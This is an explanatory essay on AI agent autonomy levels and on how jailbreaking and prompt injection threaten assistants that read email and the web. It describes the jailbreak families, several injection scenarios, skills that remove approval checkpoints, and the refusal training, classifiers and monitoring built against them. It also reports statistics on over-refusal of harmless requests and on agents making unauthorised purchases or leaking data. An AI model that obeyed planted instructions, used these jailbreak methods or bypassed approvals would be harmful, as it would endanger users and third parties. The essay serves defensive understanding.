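# How Much Autonomy Conversational AI Can Safely Have Under Jailbreaking and Prompt Injection

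## How a conversational model becomes an agent, and whose text it reads

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that continue whatever text they receive, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Early chatbots could only answer. Companies have since connected them to mailboxes, web browsers and payment cards, so a model's output can now be an action, such as sending an email or paying a bill. These systems face two kinds of attack. In jailbreaking, users try to make a model do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model reads and follows them against its user's wishes. How much these systems can safely do on their own depends on how often the attacks succeed and what a system can access when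 they do.

### One window of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, units of text about as long as a word or part of one, and computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that means "stop". The model keeps no memory between exchanges. According to *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025), it works from a context window of limited length, which holds the instructions about its role, the conversation so far and the latest message. Software adds each finished reply to the window. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because software feeds the model the conversation again every time.

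In a commercial product, the window usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users. An airline's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only bookings. The user's messages and the model's replies follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, defines the input as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's replies) or tool (a program's output). It splits the standing instructions into system messages, which come from OpenAI, and developer messages, which come from whoever builds the product. The application sets each message's role, and the model cannot change it. Developers may also insert assistant messages that the model never produced.

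### From replies to actions

A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox or load a web page. The window lists the available tools, with a description of each and the required request format. To use a tool, the model writes a request in that format, which is known as a tool call. The model still only writes text, and ordinary software reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the window as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer sequence. An agent is a model in a loop of this kind. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering guide published by Anthropic in September 2025, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM means large language model.

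An assistant might be able to read one person's email, browse the web, send messages and pay bills. The user asks it to pay the electricity bill that came this week. The model first outputs a call to the mail tool to search for recent messages about electricity. The software runs the search and adds four emails to the context window. The model runs again and outputs a call to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number copied from one of the emails. The software makes the payment and returns a confirmation. The model runs a third time, writes that the bill is paid, and marks its turn as finished.

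*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in six steps, with two optional stages before the tool call in which the agent fetches documents from a database and reasons in writing about what to do next. In the electricity example, the user supplied one sentence, and nearly everything else that shaped the payment came from whoever had sent the four emails.

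Assistants much like this one are already on sale. In November 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Google's version was now free in six countries. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), it draws on the user's emails, calendar, passwords, files and payment cards. In one demonstration it phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service and put the appointment in the calendar in under five minutes. It can also shop and check out, and users can set a hard spending cap beforehand.

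OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement from December 2026, describes assistants that watch for events such as a price drop on a television the user has just bought, and start a refund request "once you approve". CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported in October that Anthropic has a waiting list for its own assistant, Claude Duet, which competes with OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. A spending cap limits the size of a mistake but lets the purchase go ahead without review, while an approval step requires a person to review the action whatever its size.

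### Open-ended input

Input is open-ended when nothing restricts its topic, format or author before the model reads it. By contrast, a booking bot on a dentist's website might work like a form, with code that accepts only a date from a calendar, a treatment from a list of six and a phone number. The bot can only add appointments, so about the worst a hostile visitor can do is book a slot and not turn up. The developer can work this out in advance because the possible inputs fall into a few known types and the program handles each in its own way. As Wang and colleagues put it, ordinary programs have isolated interfaces for different inputs, whereas an agent keeps everything in a single context.

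The developer cannot make such an inventory for the email assistant. A message can arrive in any language, on any subject, from anyone who knows or guesses the address, and the assistant may open web pages that did not exist when the developer tested it. The assistant can also combine its few tools (search, read, browse, send, pay) into an unlimited number of sequences.

Open-ended input does less damage when the model's output is narrow. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a filter for blog comments that must answer only whether a comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a line telling language models that it is not spam. OpenAI wants the model to disregard that line. If it fails to, one advert gets through. The same failure in the email assistant could send a message in the user's name or move the user's money, so the danger of open-ended input has to be judged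 together with the tools the model can use.

### Why the model has no built-in line between instructions and data

Conventional secure systems keep code, which the machine executes, separate from data, which it only processes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that this separation blurs in language-model applications because the user's commands and a stranger's document are both natural language in the same context window. The models process every token through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to the others, and *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of any token-level mechanism for telling instructions from data.

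*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a formal version. The model's input is $s \Vert u$, the developer's trusted instructions $s$ followed by untrusted text $u$. The same function $E$ turns each token in both parts into a list of numbers, its embedding. The model is a function $f$ that takes $E(s \Vert u)$ and returns a probability for each possible action, including producing text, calling a tool and writing to memory. Every token also has a provenance, trusted or untrusted, but $f$ does not receive it as an input.

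So $f$ cannot respond directly to where text came from. Suppose the developer's instructions end with "Reply in French." Now suppose they stop one sentence earlier, and a stranger's document begins with "Reply in French." The joined sequence is the same in both cases, so the probabilities are the same, even though nobody entitled to ask for French did so in the second case.

Real applications avoid that exact collision by putting markers between the sources. This weakens the formal point, because a model can learn to obey text after one marker and not text after another. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence. They are evidence about where text came from, and the model may give that evidence too little weight when a document imitates the tone or layout of a real instruction. The *Lifecycle* survey concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering practice but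 not a hard security boundary. *LLMON* attempts to improve on them with typed, numbered blocks and a rule that only explicitly invoked instructions run, but it still relies on further training to make the model respect the blocks.

So the weighting comes from training. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions, with its own fixed rules at the top, then system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Tool results, file attachments and quoted text come last and have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. This ranking describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not fully match the Model Spec. This is partly because no training process can cover every situation, and partly because a model may give the right outputs in training for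 unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

Labels also record only who delivered a piece of text, not who wrote it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for sensitive numbers and forward them to an outside address. The whole message correctly carries the user role, but the user may never have read the last line. The intended response is to write the summary and ask about the odd request. OpenAI says that when developers paste untrusted text into their own messages without marking it off, planted instructions can be "extremely difficult" for the model to tell from the developer's.

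Long tasks make it even harder to tell where text came from. Anthropic describes agents that summarise a nearly full context window and continue from the summary, or that save notes outside the window and read them back. A sentence from a web page can end up in the agent's own summary or notes with nothing to show that someone else wrote it.

### Who may ask the assistant for what

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares the developer to an employer whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without needing reasons. Users get roughly the trust due to an adult member of the public. Askell and Carlsmith, the document's main writers, call the people whose instructions count "principals" and distinguish them from third parties, whose interests the model should consider but whose instructions it does not have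 to follow. Combining these roles with OpenAI's ranking gives roughly the following division for the email assistant.

| Who writes the text | How it reaches the window | What the writer may ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | System prompt | Anything within the model company's rules, including limits on what users can change |
| User | Chat messages | Anything the developer and the model company leave open, including spending the user's own money |
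| Correspondents | Emails the assistant opens | Nothing, unless the user tells the assistant to act on their message |
| Website authors | Pages the assistant loads | Nothing, unless the user tells the assistant to follow the page |
| Tool makers | Tool descriptions and tool results | Correct use of the tool, and no say over the task |

Tool makers don't fit well into OpenAI's ranking of authority. A tool's results have no authority, but its description sits in a system or developer message, and instructions take the authority of the message that contains them. A developer who connects another company's tool and copies in that company's description may therefore be giving the company the developer's own authority.

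Users are hard to classify for a different reason: in jailbreaking, the user is the attacker. Wang and colleagues class both the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted, which is sensible when the attacker is a third party. Anthropic allows for jailbreakers by saying that if text in a user's message claims to come from the developer, Claude should give it no more than a user's level of trust. The exception is text that asks Claude to be more cautious, which Claude can follow because it would grant the same request to a user.

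Making the assistant ignore every instruction in emails and web pages from the correspondents and website authors in the table would remove much of what makes it useful. When a user says "pay the electricity bill", the assistant has to take the amount and account number from the power company's email. Coding assistants likewise follow the instruction files in a project, as their users expect. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective in existing tests because they suppress this kind of material, but that they do not carry over to realistic tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads.

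OpenAI therefore asks the model to judge which instructions in tool results to follow. It should ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. In one example, the user tells the assistant to carry out the security updates listed on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include switching off two-factor authentication. The user did delegate the task and the page is the right one, so only the content of the request can reveal the attack. This judgement is difficult because the model making it is the one the attacker is trying to mislead, and the attacker's text is in its context window.

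A person can be the second judge, but people are slow, and an assistant that asks about everything saves nobody any work. OpenAI says that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that constant trivial requests could teach users to approve automatically. It requires the user and assistant to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. How much that understanding should permit depends on the product and the user. The email assistant could read and summarise on its own, or also reply to known contacts, or pay familiar bills up to a limit, or pay anyone whose invoice looks right. How much may it do before a person checks, given that strangers can write into its context window at any time?

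## What autonomy means and how its levels are defined

Writers on AI often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish the two and define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is "designed to operate without user involvement". Involvement can range from direct control to light supervision. The user is the person or other AI agent that makes the initial request. Several later frameworks and surveys have adopted this definition of autonomy.

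### Autonomy, agency, capability and permission

Agency, in the same essay, is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. The essay uses "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, and takes no position on whether software can have intentions. An agent's tools largely determine how much agency it has. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can call a calculator but can't browse the web. If it runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculations without supervision, it has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for the user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer worried about an agent can therefore reduce its agency by removing tools, or its autonomy by making it ask for feedback more often.

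*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) rates autonomy and agency on separate five-level scales and gives a rule for telling them apart. Autonomy covers whether a human must approve an action, and agency covers whether anyone can undo it, because that depends on the tool and the practical cost of reversing its effects. For example, a bank transfer is equally hard to reverse whether or not the user approved it.

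Capability is how well an agent performs, usually on benchmarks. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can have high autonomy in a simple, well-defined job. Permission is a policy on how much autonomy an agent is allowed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level", which an organisation sets according to how much accountability it will accept for an application. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay at the lower three of its five levels, where people either start each task or supervise the agent as it works. Technical access rights, such as whether the email assistant has a payment tool, are part of agency rather than permission.

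### The five levels

Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role. The table lists the controls they consider essential at each level, with examples from products and research systems as of June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Control the user keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Does the planning, and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant |
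| 2 | Collaborator | Sees shared progress and can take over the work at any point | OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives detailed feedback and requests changes | Gemini Deep Research, which writes research reports |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and can set the conditions for asking | Devin, a software-engineering agent |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, which automates research |

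The essay compares the five levels using the same request at each one, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer stay the same throughout. The same comparison works for the email assistant, with the request "pay the electricity bill that came this week".

At Level 1 the user opens the mailbox, finds the bill and decides when to pay it. The assistant summarises the bill when asked. It may offer to fill in the payment form, but does so only if the user accepts. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people learning a skill.

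At Level 2, the assistant drafts a plan to find the bill, compare it with last month's, and pay it. The user edits the plan but keeps the comparison, perhaps because they know the heating was broken for a week. The user and the assistant then work in parallel. If the assistant starts paying the wrong supplier, the user can take over the form and pay the right one.

A Level 3 assistant does most of the work itself and asks questions only the user can answer, such as which account to use and whether to pay now or on the due date. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may not be able to take over the form.

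At Level 4, the user specifies in advance which actions need approval, such as payments over €100. For those payments, the assistant chooses the account and date, prepares the payment and shows a button to confirm it. It pays bills under €100 without asking. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in who makes the choices. In the essay's example, a Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a Level 4 agent picks the format itself and asks only for a yes or no.

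At Level 5 the assistant pays without asking the user, and if a login fails it looks for another way. The user can read the log or switch the assistant off, but can't correct the amount. Feng and colleagues note that other researchers oppose building fully autonomous agents at all. They themselves think the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow for exceptions where a sandbox keeps the agent from affecting the outside world, or where the material is so complex that involving the user would make the result worse.

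### Earlier scales

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated levels of automation back to the ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later argued that automation can apply separately to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A machine could be fully automatic in one and manual in the others.

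The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars. *Automated Driving* (2014), from the engineering body SAE International, summarises its standard J3016, which has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2 the human driver monitors the road, and from Level 3 the system monitors it. At Level 3 the driver must still respond when the system alerts them to take over, while a Level 4 system can handle the situation even if the driver doesn't respond.

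The standard also restricts Levels 1 to 4 to particular driving modes, such as low-speed traffic jams or high-speed cruising. Only Level 5 covers every condition that a human driver could manage. So a claim that a car is at Level 4 is incomplete unless it also states the driving conditions. The five levels for agents don't specify operating conditions, which matters for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

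### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy doesn't have to rise as models improve. They support this with the exercise above, which keeps the model, tools and request the same and produces all five levels by changing only the interface and the agent's instructions.

This establishes that developers can separate autonomy from capability, but the level they set may change in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy in use as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model may stop to ask a question, the user may switch off approvals, and the product determines which of these is easy. The study also supports the idea that autonomy depends on more than capability. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted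 work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone were responsible.

If developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, outsiders may want to know what they chose. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. A developer would submit a working agent to a third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could use the certificate to decide how to work with the agent.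 If the agent were given a new tool or placed in a new environment, the certificate would be invalid until the developer renewed it.

In the proposed test, called an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user becomes gradually more involved, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. This procedure partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. An incompetent agent that cannot ask for help fits the definition of Level 5, but it would fail the first round and so miss the Level 5 rating. A regulator might care less about how much help an agent needs to succeed than about how much it can do when it is failing and nobody is involved.

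User settings also complicate certificates. If the email assistant is certified at Level 4 but the user can turn off every approval, the certificate describes an agent that many people aren't running unless it covers the most permissive setting.

### Agents that are hard to place

Approval before each action is a Level 1 control. At Level 1 the user should also do the planning, so an agent that asks before each action but plans for itself has features of two levels. If the user always says yes, the agent's level stays the same because its design hasn't changed, but in effect the agent does whatever it proposes. Claude Code users come close to this, approving 97% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But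 users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more carefully than single commands.

Feng and colleagues imagine two agents, one that can earn money on its own and one that can do so only after a simple approval from its user, and conclude that the risks are similar. An autonomy level is more informative alongside a record of how often users refuse approval.

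An agent that reads the inbox every night and leaves a summary, without ever asking anything, is at Level 5 when levels are defined by the user's role. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, it automates acquiring and analysing information and leaves deciding and acting to the person. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it has high autonomy and low agency, like the calculator agent, so the level is hard to interpret without a list of the agent's tools. A "read-only" label should also be checked, because an agent that can load any web address can send information out in the address itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, reports that researchers found URL-based attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser that extracted data from connected services.

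Many agents operate at different levels for different actions. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-using assistant, anywhere from Level 2 to Level 4, with approval required for sensitive steps such as checkout. They warn that an assistant can go from answering questions to acting on websites in the same chat window, and users may not realise when a request will have real consequences. The car standard assigns levels to features, so one vehicle can operate at several. The email assistant could likewise be at Level 5 for sorting mail, Level 4 for replies to known contacts and Level 1 for payments. Separate levels are clearer than one level for the whole product, but the actions still affect each other. For example, the user may approve a payment to an account number that came from an email the assistant selected unsupervised.

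An autonomy level describes one agent in relation to one user, and that user may be another agent. If the email assistant hands the bill to a bookkeeping agent, the assistant becomes that agent's user. The bookkeeping agent could then have a low autonomy level because the assistant approves its every step, even though no person is involved. Finding out what a person controls requires tracing the delegation back to that person. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines AI in the workplace, points out that even the person who interacts with an AI system may not have chosen its autonomy level and may not be responsible for the consequences.

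### How much autonomy people grant

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and mostly concern programming. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

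Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the figures as a change in the form of oversight. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that users interrupt at the right moments. Experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, whereas there is no equivalent test for an email that has already been sent.

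The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in minimal ones (87%). A Claude model classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. Irreversible actions were rare across all agents, but Anthropic's example of one, sending an email to a customer, would be routine for an email assistant.

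People keep more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, with about five for novices and twelve for experts, so users who understood the task better delegated more per prompt.

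Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to a wider range of products, rating 30 agents available at the end of 2025. They put chat assistants mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. Business platforms were at Levels 1 to 2 while an employee set up an agent, but the finished agents often ran at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by events such as a new email. Four of the 30 products ran autonomously with no documented way to stop an agent. The ratings are based on public documents and demonstrations, not systematic tests of the agents' behavior, so they describe how the agents are designed better than how they are used. The AI Agent Index website reports 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, only four of which have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

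Since then, approving each action has stopped being the norm in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In August the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges risky, usually without involving the user. This counts as more autonomy on the five-level scale because the user does less, even though the classifier checks every action. The scale doesn't measure whether the classifier is a better judge than the user.

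### What the levels leave out

The levels measure only the user's involvement, so two assistants at the same level can have very different exposure to attack, depending on who can write the text they read. For example, two Level 4 assistants might pay bills with the same payment tool and the same €100 approval threshold. One takes bills only from the power company's billing system, and the other takes them from an open inbox. Anyone with the user's address could send the second assistant a forged €90 bill, and it would pay without asking the user.

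Text can also change the level itself. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines whether "skills", packages of instructions that people write for agents to load, loosen or tighten human oversight. The software around the model enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only because an instruction tells the agent to ask. A skill can remove the instruction-based checkpoints and guide the agent around the enforced ones, for example by telling it to add an option that forces a command through. If the email assistant asks before paying only because its system prompt tells it to, it stays at Level 4 only as long as the model gives that sentence more weight than anything else in the context window.

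## Jailbreaking: when the user is the attacker

Users who jailbreak a model are attacking restrictions set by the developer or the model company, but the people harmed are usually third parties. For example, a user might want the email assistant to write to hundreds of pensioners while posing as their bank. The model would normally refuse, so the user looks for a way of asking that gets past the refusal. The pensioners never see the conversation. A few jailbreaks mainly endanger the user, such as those that draw out advice on self-harm.

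Jailbreaking overlaps with direct prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, uses the latter term for a user's attempts to override system or developer instructions. "Jailbreaking" describes an aim rather than this method, so it also covers a user who gets forbidden information out of a model with an empty system prompt. That user hasn't overridden any instruction in the context window, because the model learned the restriction in training.

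Ordinary misuse doesn't break any restriction. A scammer who asks the assistant for a polite payment reminder will get one, because honest people send them too. Making the model's refusals harder to break wouldn't prevent this. A model can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. In workplace tests that OpenAI built around ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, even under its usual rules about asking for confirmation.

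### The main kinds of jailbreak

Researchers had described most kinds of jailbreak by 2024. Some of the earliest use role-play or false framing, in which the user invents a character or situation that supposedly exempts the model from its rules. Shen and colleagues collected prompts of this kind from online communities for *"Do Anything Now"* (2023). *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes gradual escalation, in which the user starts with harmless messages and approaches the forbidden subject in small steps, so no single message looks alarming. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil and colleagues, 2024) shows that a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can lead a model to comply too.

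Other methods depend less on persuasion. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes a program that searches for text that makes a model more likely to comply. The text it finds often looks like nonsense to a person. Users can also disguise or encode a request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains that this can work because a model learns to read many more forms of text than its safety training covers. Finally, a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent and combine the answers, perhaps using several models, as *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed.

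Disguising a request often makes the model's answer worse, because the model reasons less well when it has to work through the disguise. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by giving Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 49% under one disguising technique and 32.3% under another. The losses reassured them less than the gap between the two techniques worried them, since the gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

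### Training the model to refuse

The first defence is to train the model to resist misuse. After its initial training, developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals or safe partial answers. They also need to include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, paired with helpful answers, or the model will learn to refuse whole topics. They then add jailbreaks to the training data. OpenAI uses other models, including one called GPT-Red, to write attacks, and trains its models to withstand them.

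OpenAI tested the result by giving Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with all safeguards outside the model switched off. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
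| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is real, but the table exaggerates it. The attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low scores were to be expected. Astra's scores are more informative, particularly because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Still, the prompts were a fixed list, whereas a determined user would respond to a refusal by trying something else. OpenAI also tested models against attackers that adapt over many turns. A model passes these tests only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

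Stronger refusals can also turn away more honest users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Over the same period, wrong refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The 82.9% is lower than the biology figures in the table even though not all of SecureBio's requests were jailbreaks, perhaps because SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about what a model should refuse.

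### Classifiers around the model

A refusal comes from the same model that is reading the attacker's text. Companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs that estimate whether a conversation is harmful and can stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's design, which begins with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document on Claude's behaviour. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each entry, and the researchers produce more by translating and rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

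Two classifiers learn from the examples. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful ($y=1$) given the first $T'$ tokens. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off. The user doesn't have to wait for a check of the whole answer.

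The design targets universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as methods that reliably get detailed harmful information for the vast majority of questions in a subject. They worry about non-experts who want to build a weapon. A non-expert needs correct answers to many questions in a row and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works once or twice is of little use.

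Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a classifier-protected prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to show a success, but the attack exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

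The prototype refused too many requests for everyday use, so the team built a more lenient version that needed less compute. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks often mentioned alongside the low refusal rate were on the prototype.

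Later testing found weaknesses in the two-classifier design. An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss a harmful one written in coded language, and an input classifier can miss a harmful request scattered through a long, innocent document. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a classifier that needs little compute in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations.

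In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed while processing the text. In its basic form, the probe estimates harm at each token as $\sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$, where $\psi$ is the list of the model's internal numbers at that token, $W$ gives each number a learned weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier, and the system then decided using a weighted average of the two scores.

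The next table compares the four systems. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
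| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The savings are much better established than the gain in security. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems, but experts working outside it found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

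The refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct, so most people will rarely have a harmless request refused. Mistaken refusals mainly affect scientists, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

Anthropic now uses classifiers to sell one model with two sets of limits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that both have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is available to everyone, but only vetted partners can use Mythos. In the company's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when Fable's classifiers detect a restricted subject such as cybersecurity. This makes a wrong decision less harmful to honest users, who still get an answer. Anthropic considers the cybersecurity safeguards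 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

These classifiers cover far more than weapons. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and penetration testing (authorised hacking of a system to find its flaws). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is equally strong. If so, more than half of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless.

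### Monitoring and account action

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time will miss a task that a user has spread over ten. OpenAI expects users to combine permitted steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", so it also monitors accounts. When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes people review it. OpenAI can then restrict what the account may do, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the user. It also trained Astra to apply a second, stricter boundary to such accounts and refuse most security work that could serve either attack or defence.

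Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI gives vetted researchers looser limits but still monitors them, partly because an attacker might take over a trusted account.

Account action mainly hinders attackers who need many attempts. The testers in Anthropic's programme could fail hundreds of thousands of times between them, whereas a customer who kept failing might lose the account. Account action does much less against someone who copies a working jailbreak from the internet and succeeds at the first attempt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, also warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wants, and could interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

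### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by attacking them, often in partnership with AI companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. But the effort required increased between two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's protection against biological misuse and over 7 hours to break the second's.

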